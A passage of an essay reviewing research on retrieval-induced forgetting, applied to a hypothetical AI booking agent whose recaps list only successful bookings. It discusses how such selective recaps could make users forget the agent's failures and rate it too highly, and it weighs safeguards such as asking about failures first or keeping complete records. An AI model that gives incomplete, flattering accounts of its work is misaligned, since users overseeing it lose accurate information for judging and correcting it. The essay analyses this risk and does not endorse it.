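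The first major meta-analysis of RIF, by Murayama and colleagues, combined 143 papers containing 512 separate samples of participants. The average effect was 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.38. By convention, 0.2 to 0.3 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. In the 221 samples that reported recall rates in enough detail, RIF lowered recall by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

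The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers test memory.

| Final test | Samples | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Category name only ("fruit") | 230 | 0.47 |
| Category name and first letters ("fruit: ba") | 112 | 0.27 |
| Recognition ("was 'banana' on the list?") | 58 | 0.32 |
| Independent cue ("monkey" for "banana") | 67 | 0.16 |
| Indirect tests, such as reaction times | 42 | 0.18 |

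Much of the difference between the first two rows probably comes from people recalling the practiced items first. The average loss was 10.9 points when they could answer in any order and 4.5 points when researchers controlled the order. More than half of the loss on an open-ended test may therefore arise during the test. A user who thinks of the good bookings first would then find the bad ones harder to recall, and asking about failures first might avoid this part of the loss. Blocking isn't necessarily the cause, though, because recalling the successes during the test could also suppress the failures.

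The average effect was larger in comparisons with people who did no practice (0.51 in 37 samples) than in comparisons of items within the same people (0.34 in 479 samples). The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but like the campus tour study, it suggests that the usual baseline may understate the harm.

Murayama and colleagues conclude that the evidence mostly supports inhibition. One of them, Storm, is a prominent advocate of that account, but some of the findings are hard to explain by blocking alone. In 11 samples, people tried to complete cues that had no solution, such as "fruit: wo". They could not strengthen any fruit by recalling it, yet they later forgot the fruits they had studied, with an effect size of 0.28. Restudy, which does strengthen the repeated items, caused no reliable forgetting in 17 samples (0.07). Words that come readily to mind for their category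 were forgotten more than obscure ones (0.51 against 0.18). With the order of recall controlled, the figures were 0.49 and zero, although these came from only four samples.

Other findings are hard to explain by inhibition. In seven samples, people practiced recalling the category from its member, which should not make the members compete. The average effect was 0.37, but results varied widely between papers, and the two that found forgetting both came from critics of inhibition. Older adults and children showed almost as much RIF as young adults, though many psychologists believe their mental control is weaker. RIF was also about as large for categories learned only during the experiment (0.33 in 175 samples) as for familiar ones such as fruit. Critics say such new categories should produce little competition. A category such as "bookings my assistant made this spring" is also new to an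 agent's user, who therefore can't count on its newness to prevent forgetting.

The two sides disagree most about how to interpret the strength of the practiced items. Blocking implies that the more practice strengthens some items, the worse people should recall the others. Murayama and colleagues found this relationship across 173 samples, but not in the 52 samples that controlled the order of recall. They take this as strong evidence against blocking. Raaijmakers objects that experiments differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to be conclusive. Other researchers have looked for the relationship among participants within a single experiment and have not found it either.

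Raaijmakers's simulations show why that second kind of evidence is weak. Blocking was the only cause of forgetting in the simulated experiments, yet the average correlation between a participant's practice effect and RIF was just 0.02, and only 6.4% of the experiments produced a significant correlation. When he replaced each right or wrong answer with the model's underlying probability of recall, the average correlation rose to 0.66. Luck in recalling or missing individual words had hidden the relationship. This criticism applies directly to studies that compare participants, but less to the comparison across 52 samples, where averaging removes much of the luck.

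Brain recordings provide a further test. *Electrophysiological correlates of competitor activation predict retrieval-induced forgetting* describes an experiment that varied how strongly competing items were associated with the cue while people tried to recall a target. As the title indicates, signs of activity in the competing memories predicted later forgetting, which fits the claim that people suppress memories that compete. Jonker and colleagues had already cautioned that the signals in earlier brain studies might instead reflect people's use of context, and the same doubt could apply here.

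The meta-analysis covers work published before August 2012, so it includes neither the Waterloo experiments nor the replies to them. The studies it compares also differ in many ways besides the one of interest. According to the meta-analysis, most theorists accept that competition plays some role but disagree about whether inhibition also contributes. A combination of the two seems the most plausible explanation of its results.

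### Asking directly whether anything went wrong

The accounts differ in practice when someone asks a more specific question. In Raaijmakers's model, using two cues at once multiplies the strengths of their links to each item, which directs the search toward items that fit both. Suppose the cue "went wrong" has a link of strength 1 to each failed booking and 0.1 to each successful one. Combining these strengths with the earlier figures for "travel bookings" gives the following chances.

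| Question | Chance that one search finds a failure | Chance of finding the missed flight in ten searches |
|---|---|---|
| "How did the bookings go?", no recap | 40% | 65% |
| "How did the bookings go?", after the recap | 18% | 37% |
| "Did any booking go wrong?", no recap | 87% | 91% |
| "Did any booking go wrong?", after the recap | 69% | 85% |

The strengths are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The recap lowers the chance of recalling the missed flight by 28 percentage points with the general question, but by only about 6 with the specific question, because the successes then hardly compete with it. If the recap had suppressed the memory itself, the specific question should help less.

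Tests with independent cues come closest to measuring this. Their average effect of 0.16 is about a third of the effect with the category name alone, so using a new cue seems to avoid much of the forgetting. The forgetting that remains is a problem for a pure blocking account. Critics reply that the cues may not really be independent, because someone who sees "monkey" may think "it was one of the fruits" and search with the old cue after all. But Murayama and colleagues report that RIF disappeared when Weller and colleagues told people to do exactly that. The old cue seems to have helped, so the forgetting is unlikely to come from people using it on their own.

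"Did any booking go wrong?" is only partly independent, since it still mentions bookings. A question about what happened in Porto in March would be more independent, and "Did you miss your flight to Porto?" would be a recognition test. The average effect in recognition tests was 0.32, even though the question itself supplies the answer and so might be expected to prevent blocking. Verde and Perfect have argued that people often recognize something by recollecting details of the original occasion, and that competition can impair this search like any other. In their experiments, RIF in recognition came from this kind of recollection. A user may therefore agree that they missed the flight, yet have trouble remembering that they had to spend a night in a hotel as a result.

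Even a complete recovery would not settle the theoretical dispute, because some versions of the inhibition account hold that people suppress the link between a cue and a memory rather than the memory itself. Murayama and colleagues consider this a sensible way for memory to work, since an item that interferes in one situation may be useful in another. On that view, too, a user who could not recall the missed flight when asked about "travel bookings" could remember it as soon as someone mentioned Porto.

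## The view that a partial reminder can bring omitted events back

A recap that leaves out the failures might also help a user remember them. Someone who reads about their hotel in Porto a week after the trip may think back to the trip, and so to the flight they missed. Psychologists call it retrieval-induced facilitation when recalling some items helps people recall others. Karl-Heinz Bäuml and his colleagues at Regensburg University have found that selective recall can impair or improve memory for the remaining items, depending largely on how long after the event it takes place.

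### How recalling one event can cue another

Like the context account from the University of Waterloo, their explanation relies on mental context, but here practice takes people back to the original event instead of becoming a separate occasion that they think back to later. Context drifts, so after some hours a person's state of mind no longer matches the one in which they learned something, and recall gets worse. Recalling one item partly restores the old context, which then cues other items from the same time. For the user in Porto, remembering the hotel might bring back the rush and heat of that day, and with them the airport.

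Bäuml and Kliegl propose that selective recall restores context as well as triggering inhibition and blocking, and that the balance of these processes changes with time. Right after an event, the context has barely changed, so there is little to restore, and inhibition and blocking dominate. Later, restoring the context helps more, and competition between the memories may also have weakened.

An experiment that Bäuml and Samenieh published in 2010 suggests that a change in context matters more than the passage of time. People learned a list of words, and the researchers then told them either to forget it or to keep remembering it while they learned another. Recalling some words from the first list made its other words harder to recall for people told to remember it, but easier for people told to forget it, although no long interval had passed. A user who considers a trip finished may be in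 a similar position to the people told to forget.

### Practice after two minutes, twenty minutes and a week

Kriechbaum and Bäuml (2023), in *The critical importance of timing of retrieval practice*, looked for the delay at which practicing some words stops harming recall of the others and starts helping it. In their first experiment, 224 students at German universities, in eight groups of 28, studied 15 unrelated nouns for six seconds each. After 2, 8, 14 or 20 minutes of puzzles and arithmetic, half of the students practiced recalling ten of the words from their first two letters, in two rounds. The other half spent the same time putting sets of three numbers in order. Everyone then counted for two minutes and took a test that gave the first letter of each word and asked for the five unpracticed words first.

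The second experiment used different words and filler tasks, with intervals of 2, 11 and 20 minutes and again 28 people per group. The table shows how much better or worse the practice groups recalled the unpracticed words than the control groups did. The percentage points are the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals, and *d* expresses the same difference in standard deviations.

| Interval between study and practice | First experiment | Second experiment |
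|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | −26 points (*d* = 1.00) | −16 points (*d* = 0.73) |
| 8 minutes | +7 points, not significant | – |
| 11 minutes | – | −2 points, not significant |
| 14 minutes | −1 point, not significant | – |
| 20 minutes | +22 points (*d* = 0.98) | +25 points (*d* = 1.07) |

The groups were small, so the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval at eight minutes runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 19, so practice may have had an effect then that the experiment could not detect. But the reversal between 2 and 20 minutes is large, and it appeared in both experiments. After 20 minutes, practice had undone ordinary forgetting, since students recalled the unpracticed words about as well as a separate group tested almost immediately after study.

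In a third experiment, with 196 students, the practice came two hours, two days or seven days after study. It improved recall of the unpracticed words by a similar amount at all three intervals. After two hours, it again brought recall back to roughly the level of immediate testing, but after seven days recall remained about 21 points below that level, so practice had reversed only part of the forgetting.

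If these results apply to agents, most recaps come late enough to help users remember the events they omit. An agent that reports on a booking within two minutes might make the user forget related bookings, while an evening summary or a weekly digest would help the user remember them. Kriechbaum and Bäuml think the turning point will usually come within minutes, though later for material whose parts compete more strongly.

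### How long the benefit could last

In all three experiments, the final test came about two minutes after practice. Kriechbaum and Bäuml varied the time between the event and the reminder, but not the time between the reminder and the test. A delayed rating may come weeks after the recap.

Bäuml and Trißl examined this second interval in 2022 and found, according to Bäuml and Kliegl, that practice between 30 minutes and three hours after study reset the forgetting of unpracticed material. Recall returned to its original level, then declined again at the original rate. Since people forget fastest at the beginning, the benefit should be greatest right after practice and then shrink.

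One of those experiments allows a rough estimate for a monthly rating. Recall of material that people had not practiced followed a curve close to 66% × *t*^−0.09, where *t* is the number of minutes since study or since the reset. If this curve held far beyond the hours that Bäuml and Trißl measured, a user with no recap would recall about 25% of the failures after 30 days. A recap eight hours after the events would restart the curve but leave the 30-day figure at about 25%, because eight hours is such a small part of 30 days. A recap on the day before the rating would raise the figure to 34% at most, since a reset after so long would probably be incomplete. On this account, a late recap helps most when the rating follows soon afterwards.

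### When people only reread

The improvement also occurs when people only reread some of the material, which makes it more relevant to recaps than most findings on selective memory. In *Selective restudy can reset recall of forgotten information* (Trißl and Bäuml, 2022), students studied 15 nouns and then reread ten of them twice, for six seconds each time. Each group had 24 students. When the rereading came 10 minutes after study, students recalled 65.8% of the other five words immediately afterwards, compared with 51.7% in a group that had reread nothing. When it came after 30 minutes, the figures were 64.2% and 46.7%. Forgetting then restarted at about the original rate, as it had after retrieval practice.

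Other experiments have found a benefit from rereading as late as 48 hours after study, though Bäuml and Kliegl note that retrieval practice usually helps more. Rereading soon after study typically has no effect on memory for the other items. This research suggests that if users only read their recaps, an early recap would have little effect on their memory of the omitted failures, while a late one would make those failures easier to recall.

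Brain recordings offer some support for the proposed mechanism. Wirth, Pastötter and Bäuml (2021), in *Oscillatory Correlates of Selective Restudy*, recorded the brain activity of 24 people as they studied 30 words and later reread 20 of them. Rhythms in the alpha and beta bands were weaker during rereading than during study when people reread the words after ten minutes, but not when they reread them after two. The drop at ten minutes disappeared in a second experiment, in which people deliberately thought back to the study session just before rereading. This would be expected if the drop reflects the return of the old context, because these people would already have restored it. However, the evidence is indirect, because Wirth and colleagues based that interpretation partly on a similar drop in a different memory task.

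A recap of successes can bring failures back to mind and still skew a user's memory toward the successes, because rereading them makes them easier to recall. In the 10-minute experiment by Trißl and Bäuml, students recalled 87.1% of the words they had reread. If the experiment's recall rates held for six successful bookings and four failed ones, a user with no recap would recall 3.1 successes and 2.1 failures, and a user who had read a recap of the successes would recall 5.2 successes and 2.6 failures. Failures would fall from 40% to 34% of the bookings remembered.

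### Events that belong together

A reminder may also bring back omitted events without any change of context if the events are integrated, or connected in memory. Research on this began with the observation that integration prevents forgetting. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* cites work by Anderson and McCulloch from 1999 as evidence that links between items can eliminate retrieval-induced forgetting. The links have to connect practiced items with unpracticed ones. In a later experiment by Anderson and colleagues, forgetting disappeared when people looked for similarities between practiced and unpracticed items, but not when they looked for similarities among the unpracticed items alone.

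In 2006, Chan, McDermott and Roediger found that practicing some material could even improve memory for related material that was not practiced. Their participants read a coherent text about a subject such as the toucan, and some then answered questions on part of it. A day later, those who had answered questions did better on related questions they had not practiced, by 9 points in one experiment and 7 in another. In a third experiment, the gain was 10 points for people told to think of related facts while answering and zero for those told to keep their search narrow.

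In 2009, Chan varied how well readers could integrate a text and how long they waited before the final test. Some people read the sentences in their normal order and tried to connect them, while others read each paragraph's sentences in random order. Recall of the related unpracticed facts was 9 points below the baseline with the random order and a test after 20 minutes, but 9 points above it with the normal order and a test after 24 hours. The other two combinations produced no reliable effect. Chan found the same pattern with sentences such as "The orange is in the fridge", where recall was 7 points below the baseline in the first case and 11 points above it in the second.

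Chan had tested only 24 people in each of the conditions that produced the gain, so Oliva and Storm (2022) repeated those conditions in *Examining the effect size and duration of retrieval-induced facilitation*. In their first two experiments, with 64 students, recall of the related unpracticed items was 22% for the texts (baseline 19%) and 35% for the object sentences (baseline 33%), and neither difference was significant. In two more experiments, run online with 99 students, the texts again produced no reliable overall gain, but the object sentences did (47% against a baseline of 39%, averaged over two tests).

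Across all their experiments, Oliva and Storm estimate a gain of 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 6. If each user had four failed bookings, a gain of that size would mean about one extra remembered failure for every six users. The replications showed no overall forgetting either, so the more dependable finding for connected material may be that selective practice does no harm.

The gain was about as large after two weeks as after one day, although the estimates for each interval are uncertain. This conflicts with the fading benefit that Bäuml's group predicts, but the two lines of research may be measuring different processes. Participants in Chan's study and the replications practiced immediately after learning the material, when they had lost little context to restore. Oliva and Storm suggest that recalling one fact activates the facts linked to it, which then receive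 a kind of silent practice. Such practice usually has lasting effects, whereas ordinary forgetting simply resumes after context is restored.

The parts of a single project are often linked in this way. If an agent plans a trip to Porto, the flight determines the arrival time, which determines the first hotel night and the airport transfer. A user who missed the flight and lost the hotel night will probably remember the two together, so a recap that mentions the hotel could also remind them of the flight. Ten bookings for ten separate trips have fewer such links. Users may also know less about how the parts fit together than if they had made the bookings themselves. If they saw only a series of notifications over several weeks, their memory of the project may be closer to Chan's shuffled sentences than to his coherent text.

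How the user reads the recap could also matter. A user who reads it wondering how the rest of the trip went is like the people in the 2006 study who searched broadly, while one who only checks each line is more like those who searched narrowly and gained nothing.

### Why some late reviews still cause forgetting

The end-of-day photo reviews are hard to reconcile with these findings. Students in the scavenger hunts reviewed their pictures at least two hours after taking them, well past the 20-minute delay at which practice helped in Regensburg, and still forgot related pictures. Other late reviews have had the same result.

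In a 2001 experiment by MacLeod and Macrae, people read about the personality traits of two men and then practiced recalling half of one man's traits. When they practiced immediately, their later recall of his other traits was 14 points lower than their recall of the second man's traits. When they practiced a day later, the gap was 6 points and still significant. Forming an impression of a person resembles judging an agent more than learning a list of nouns does.

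Part of that gap may come from the baseline. Bäuml and Wallner (2020) point out in *Selective Retrieval in Categorized Lists* that practice after a day might have restored the original context and so improved recall of the second man's traits. The first man's traits would then look forgotten by comparison, even if practice had not impaired recall of them. The Waterloo restudy experiments could have the same problem, since they also used unpracticed categories as the baseline.

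To avoid this problem, Bäuml and Wallner used a control group that did not practice. Eighty students studied 20 words, ten from each of two categories such as spices and instruments. Three minutes or 24 hours later, half the students practiced five words from each category while the others did arithmetic. After the three-minute interval, students who had practiced recalled 63.3% of the remaining words, compared with 73.0% in the control group. After 24 hours, the figures were 55.5% and 63.5%. A second experiment, with four categories and no pause before the final test, also found forgetting at both intervals. So neither the baseline nor the interval can explain why these students forgot words while Kriechbaum and Bäuml's students remembered more.

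Two further experiments showed that categories matter. This time students practiced every word in half of the categories, and Bäuml and Wallner tested recall of the words in the other categories. Practice had no effect on this recall after three minutes but improved it after 24 hours.

| Study | Material | Interval before review | Compared with | Effect on recall of unreviewed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
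| Kriechbaum and Bäuml | One list of unrelated words | 20 minutes to 7 days | No practice | Improved, by 22 and 25 points at 20 minutes |
| Trißl and Bäuml | One list, reread only | 10 or 30 minutes | No rereading | Improved by 14 and 18 points |
| Bäuml and Wallner, same categories | Words in two categories | 24 hours | No practice | Fell by 8 points |
| Bäuml and Wallner, other categories | Words in several categories | 24 hours | No practice | Improved |
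| MacLeod and Macrae | Traits of two men | 24 hours | The other man's traits | Fell by 6 points |
| Cinel and colleagues, three of six reviewed | Students' own photographs | At least 2 hours | Unreviewed categories | Fell by 14.5 points |

The pattern could arise because members of a category compete with one another. Bäuml and Wallner add that the category name may itself restore the context. A student who sees "spice" during practice would be reminded of the study session before recalling anything. Recalling "basil" would then restore little more of the context, so it would only suppress or block "vanilla".

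*Category labels can influence the effects of selective retrieval on nonretrieved items* (Wirth and Baeuml, 2020) tested the effect of category names directly. It used a 15-minute interval and unrelated words, which presumably did not compete as members of one category. Bäuml and Kliegl report that selective recall improved memory for the other words when people had studied and recalled the words alone, but caused forgetting when each word came with a category name (bird–magpie) that appeared again as a cue. Wallner and Bäuml (2017) produced the same reversal without category names by asking people to think back for a minute to how they had felt before the study session. Bäuml and Kliegl suggest that a striking or emotional detail could also have this effect.

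The heading of a recap might therefore matter as much as its timing. "Your travel bookings" names a category, and a user who recalls the good bookings under that heading is much like the students who practiced spices. A digest of everything the agent did in March, with no headings, is more like a single mixed list. A recap of the invoices alone might even help the user remember the failed bookings, because the bookings belong to another category but date from the same weeks.

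These predictions assume that the user recalls something while reading. None of these experiments tested what a user does with a typical recap, which is merely to reread part of a category a day or more after learning it. For such rereading, the inhibition account predicts no forgetting, while the Waterloo account predicts forgetting if the user later thinks back to the evening of the recap. Bäuml's account allows for a small improvement if the heading has not already restored the whole context.

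## Whether reading a recap counts as remembering

A user who reads "Hotel in Lisbon booked" doesn't have to recall the booking. In many experiments, people forget related items after recalling part of a set, but not after seeing that part again. A recap might therefore have little effect on the user's memory of the failures, unless the user silently recalls each booking while reading about it. Psychologists disagree about how sharply the effects of recalling and seeing differ, and they have only indirect evidence of what goes on in people's minds as they listen or read.

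### Recalling a word and seeing it again

Anderson, Bjork and Bjork published an influential test of this contrast in 2000. Participants studied pairs such as Fruit–Orange. Some then practiced recalling the fruit (Fruit Or___), while others saw the fruit in full and recalled its category (Fr___ Orange). "Orange" became easier to recall by a similar amount in both groups, but only the people who had practiced recalling fruits forgot the other fruits. Anderson and colleagues concluded that strengthening some memories does not by itself impair others, and that the forgetting comes from having to select one memory among its competitors. Raaijmakers and Jakab later found forgetting when people recalled categories from their members, so the conclusion remains controversial.

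Racsmány and Keresztes (2015), in *Initial retrieval shields against retrieval-induced forgetting*, tested something closer to an agent's recap, because one of their groups only reread the words. In their first experiment, 59 people at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics studied 60 words from ten categories for five seconds each. About half then practiced 12 of the words in three rounds, typing each one from its category and first two letters. The others reread the same 12 words with their categories for the same length of time. After each round, both groups saw these 12 words and their categories again for one second each. The final test gave the first letter of each word and asked for the related unpracticed words before the practiced ones.

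Both groups remembered the practiced words better than the baseline words, but only the group that had recalled the practiced words, rather than reread them, showed reliable RIF. This does not prove that the groups differ. When Racsmány and Keresztes tested whether the type of practice changed the overall pattern of recall, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058).

In Tianjin, Chen and colleagues made the same comparison within one group of 28 students. The students recalled words themselves in one task, only reread them in another, and watched another student's answers on a screen in a third. The practiced words were weakly associated with their categories and the related unpracticed words strongly associated, so each set had its own baseline.

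| Task | Practiced words | Their baseline | Related unpracticed words | Their baseline | RIF in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling words oneself | 72% | 31% | 16% | 44% | 28 |
| Watching another student's answers | 60% | 27% | 23% | 39% | 16 |
| Rereading | 58% | 37% | 29% | 29% | 0 |

The zero for rereading depends on an unusually low baseline. The students practiced none of the baseline words in any task, so recall of them should have been similar in all three, but it ranged from 29% to 44%. Using the 37% average as the baseline for all three tasks would put RIF at about 21 points for recalling, 14 for watching someone else's answers and 8 for rereading. The order stays the same, but the gap between watching and rereading shrinks from 16 points to 6, and rereading no longer looks entirely harmless.

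Rereading does sometimes impair memory for other items. The students at Waterloo forgot related words after rereading if they had first imagined their parents' house, which changed their mental context. Racsmány and Keresztes cite other studies in which people may have forgotten related words after practicing others without recalling them, when the procedure emphasized the context of the practice. They also describe a version of the blocking account that would explain why such results are unusual. In it, recalling a word strengthens its link to the occasion, while rereading strengthens its link to the category name. Only links to the occasion affect which memories people find when they search, so ordinary rereading leaves related words about as easy to find as before.

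A recap probably has little effect on memory of the omitted failures if the user only reads it. In the restudy experiments in the meta-analysis by Murayama and colleagues, the average forgetting effect was close to zero. In the Regensburg experiments, rereading part of a list after ten minutes or more improved memory for the rest. Substantial forgetting would require the user to do more than read.

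### Signs that listeners and readers recall silently

Nobody can observe silent recall directly, so researchers have mostly inferred it from the forgetting it is supposed to cause. According to Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009), Cuc and colleagues made this inference when they found forgetting in listeners, including in free-flowing conversations. The inference is plausible, but it becomes circular if the only evidence of silent recall is the forgetting it is meant to explain.

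Chen and colleagues looked for independent evidence in the students' brain activity. About a quarter of a second after a word appeared, a signal that they associate with memory retrieval was stronger when students watched another person's answers than when they reread words. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of silent recall. But this signal did not differ reliably between rereading and the students' own recall, where the difference should have been clearest. A later signal, associated with competing memories, differed between rereading and the students' own recall, but not between rereading and watching.

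Students who watched the answers had to judge whether each word had been on their list, while students who reread words only pressed the key indicated on the screen. Some of the difference in brain activity could therefore come from making a judgment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the watching and rereading tasks overlapped in many respects and call for cautious interpretation.

The evidence from memory tests is somewhat clearer. Chen and colleagues describe four earlier experiments in which one person recalled words aloud while another listened, and both later took a memory test. Depending on the experiment, people saw only the category name, also saw a word's first letter, or had to recognize words they had studied. Speakers and listeners both showed forgetting across these formats, so interference from the practiced words on an open-ended test cannot fully explain the listeners'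 forgetting. On recognition tests, however, the effect was weaker in listeners. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that inhibition plays a smaller role in listeners than in speakers.

The difference may arise because a listener has an easier task than a speaker. The speaker has to search memory for "orange", while the listener can wait to hear it and then decide whether it sounds familiar. Recognizing a word requires much less selection among competing memories than recalling it. A recap makes it even easier to skip the search, because the answer is on the page from the start.

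*The Testing Effect in a Social Setting* supports the idea that listeners often rely on the speaker instead of recalling the material themselves. It examined whether listeners share the benefit that speakers get from recall. The two benefited similarly in only one experiment, where listeners had to monitor their own silent recall instead of the speaker's answers. Asking questions in class therefore won't help students who stay quiet unless something makes them work out the answers too. Similarly, a user who reads a recap without such a prompt may do some silent recall, but probably less than someone who has to come up with the answers.

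### Whether the speaker has to be a person

*Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?* is informative here because its listeners did not have to rate the speaker's accuracy. The 62 participants studied 60 word pairs for two seconds each. Half then sat opposite an experimenter who went through some of the words, and the other half watched a video of an assistant doing the same. Participants were told to look the speaker in the eye and listen carefully.

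Both groups forgot related words that the speaker had left out, by 15 points with the live speaker and 17 with the video. Participants rated the live speaker's social presence much higher, at 20.3 against 13.2 on a scale from 4 to 28. The practice effect, which is the improvement in memory for words the speaker mentioned, was also significantly larger with the live speaker, at 39 points against 27. The difference in forgetting was not significant. If agents work the same way, a recap from an impersonal agent might strengthen memory of the successes less than one from a colleague, but make the failures just as hard to recall.

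That comparison assumes that the agent can induce the forgetting. The conflicting study by Zhang and colleagues used audio recordings as its alternative to a live speaker, but recordings have induced forgetting elsewhere. In an experiment on group membership, listeners heard a recording of a student who had been on an exchange program and saw the student's photograph. They showed socially shared RIF if they belonged to the same social group as the speaker. The photograph may have helped. However, the participants in Tianjin saw only typed words, although the supposed partner was in the same room.

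*Social identity and socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting* (2015) concludes in its abstract that speakers and listeners are more likely to forget the same things if they belong to the same group, and proposes that memory works this way because it helps groups preserve a common identity. A user might not see a booking agent as part of any group they belong to, and so might be less inclined to recall along with it. But a mistake in the bookings could cost the user money, so they may search their memory more carefully when checking a recap than someone listening politely to a stranger would.

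None of these experiments used an AI system as the speaker, and participants always heard, saw or believed they were reading a person's words. A direct test would present the same selective text under a person's name and under an agent's, then compare what people forget. Until someone runs this test, claims that agents cause socially shared RIF rest on an analogy with human speakers.

### Lists, quizzes and stories

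A bare list of the six successful bookings is most like the rereading task. It should make the successes easier to remember, as rereading did in Tianjin, where it raised recall by 21 points. It should have little direct effect on memory of the four failures. The user's view of the agent could still become too favorable, but mainly because of the practice effect.

The list could become more like the tasks that cause forgetting if the app asked the user to confirm each booking by pressing "correct" or "incorrect". Students in the experiment by Chen and colleagues made a similar judgment about each word in another student's answers. Many users would press "correct" without thinking back, but a conscientious user would have to compare each line with their own memory. If the list contains only successes, a feature meant to keep the agent accountable might make the list's omissions harder to notice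 later.

A message such as "Remember when I found you that hotel in Lisbon?" invites recall more openly, but it also supplies most of the answer. "Which hotel did I find you in Lisbon?" is closer to the laboratory cue Fruit Or___, because the user has to produce the name. Even a failed attempt might cause forgetting, since Storm, Bjork and colleagues found in *Is retrieval success a necessary condition for retrieval-induced forgetting?* that cues with no possible answer can do so. A quiz about the agent's successes would therefore carry the greatest risk of the formats considered here. Among students in Tianjin, retrieval-induced forgetting was 12 points higher when they recalled words themselves than when they watched someone else's answers.

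The effect of a recap written as a story is harder to predict. Connected prose does not prevent RIF, since listeners have forgotten unmentioned parts of stories as well as word pairs. A description of the user's arrival in Lisbon, the walk from the station and the view from the room also gives them more to think back to than a confirmation number does, which could encourage the silent recall that suppresses related memories. But a story also connects the parts of a trip, and such connections can protect memories of unmentioned events or even bring them back. A narrative recap might cause more forgetting than a list when it covers ten unrelated bookings, and less when it covers one trip in which the hotel and the missed flight are connected. No experiment described here compares narrative recaps with lists.

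The user must also have something to recall. Speakers and listeners in these experiments had all learned the material, or lived through related events of their own, before anyone retold it. Someone who hands over ten bookings and sees nothing until the recap has no memory of the four failures for it to suppress. If the recap omits them, the user never learns about them, so reminders and better questions cannot bring them back and only a complete record would help.

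Many users would fall between these extremes. They may have glanced at a notification about a failed booking, which leaves a weak memory, or discovered the problem themselves at the airport. A user who found out at the airport will remember the missed flight but may blame the airline. The memory might then not belong to the category "bookings my assistant made", and a recap of the other bookings would be less likely to interfere with it. The agent would still get a better rating than it deserved, because the user never connected the failure with the agent.

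### Recalling everything before the recap

The remaining experiments by Racsmány and Keresztes suggest a safeguard. The researchers tested whether people who tried to recall the whole set before practicing part of it would still forget the rest.

In the second experiment, 30 people studied a list of words and immediately took a test on every word, with the category and first letter as cues. They then practiced half the words in each category, recalling them in some categories and rereading them in others. At the end, they recalled the unpracticed words about as well as they had on the initial test, whichever way they had practiced. But the experiment could not show that the initial test was the reason, because it had no unpracticed categories for comparison and no group that skipped the initial test.

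In the third experiment, 29 people took the initial test on only half of the categories. After practice, they showed forgetting in the categories left out of this test but no significant forgetting in the others. Racsmány and Keresztes point out that this could also be because words without an initial test may fade faster. So in the fourth experiment, another 29 people took the initial test on all the categories and then practiced words from only half of them, which restored the standard baseline. They showed no RIF, and they recalled the baseline words about as well as people in the first experiment, who had taken no initial test, so faster fading does not seem to be the explanation.

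The evidence for protection is promising but inconclusive. Racsmány and Keresztes compared RIF in the fourth experiment with RIF in the first, and the difference again fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055). They made this comparison after the fact, between participants in separate experiments.

They think the context account explains the protection best. On this account, people think back to the initial test, which includes every word, whether or not they practice it later. Blocking explains the result less well, because an initial test should strengthen all the words about equally, and later practice could still make the practiced words stronger than the rest. Inhibition can explain it if words that people have already recalled compete less during practice, though Racsmány and Keresztes say that inhibition theories do not explain why this should happen.

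An agent could do the equivalent by asking the user to go over the whole job before it shows any selective recap. The initial test gave a cue for every word, so a closer match would be to list all ten bookings without their outcomes and ask how each one went. A general question such as "How was your trip?" would be a poor substitute. Saving the answers would also preserve a judgment that no later recap could influence.

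The timing might matter. In Budapest, participants took the initial test immediately after studying and began practice about a minute later. A user might not get the questions until the end of the week. By then the user may have forgotten some of the failures, and trying to recall them might offer less protection.

Even if users were fully protected from retrieval-induced forgetting (RIF), much of the bias would remain, because practice still made the practiced words easier to recall after an initial test.

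## Which failures are forgotten, and for how long

Retrieval-induced forgetting (RIF) would be a small problem for delayed ratings if either of two objections is correct. First, a user who spent a night at the airport because of an agent's mistake seems unlikely to forget it, whatever a recap leaves out. Second, recalling the successes might impair memory of the failures for only a few hours, in which case the memory would recover long before the user gives a rating weeks later. The experiments support the second objection better than the first.

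### Memories of September 11

Many Americans believe they will never forget how they spent September 11, 2001, and have often talked about it. Coman, Manier and Hirst, in *Forgetting the Unforgettable Through Conversation* (2009), used these memories as a hard test for RIF. In their first experiment, 20 people who were living in the New York area at the time answered a questionnaire about what they did that day, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories such as time and location. An interviewer then asked about half of the answers in half of the categories. Finally, participants saw statements such as "I woke up at" followed by a time, and pressed a key as fast as they could to show whether each statement matched their memory.

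People took longer to recognize an unmentioned answer if the interview had covered others from the same category (*d* = 0.56). For example, someone who had just told the interviewer when they woke up would be slower to confirm when they heard about the attacks. Participants also tended to mistakenly reject more of these answers, but that difference was not significant. In the second experiment, 22 other people talked in pairs about their day for around seven minutes. Speakers and listeners were both slower to recognize related unmentioned details of their own day, but neither group made significantly more errors.

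So even vivid, well-rehearsed memories can be affected, but the effect was mild. Participants still recognized the details but took longer to do so. Coman and colleagues call this inaccessibility rather than forgetting, and they had doubted that a single conversation could do more. They also tested mostly routine details of a momentous day, such as when someone woke up. By analogy, a user would still know that they missed a flight, but might take longer to remember that the agent had ignored a message about it. That delay could matter if the user rates the agent in a few seconds. Coman and colleagues suggest that how easily people remember something may matter more than whether they can remember it when pressed.

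### Good and bad personal memories

In *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012) measured whether people failed to recall personal memories at all. In each of four experiments, participants described 30 events from their lives in response to cues such as "happy", "tragedy" and "patient". On a second day, pairs studied one partner's memories. In two of the experiments, one person then recalled half the memories for half the cues, three times each, while the other rated how relevant each memory was to their own identity. In the other two, the pairs talked about the memories. Everyone later had a minute per cue to recall as many memories as they could. The table gives the results for listeners.

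| Pairs and task | Mentioned (Rp+) | Unrelated, unmentioned (Nrp) | Related, unmentioned (Rp−) | RIF in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 pairs of strangers, set practice | 74% | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| 20 couples, set practice | 76% | 62% | 36% | 26 |
| 22 pairs of strangers, conversation | 66% | 55% | 24% | 31 |
| 20 couples, conversation | 78% | 66% | 36% | 30 |

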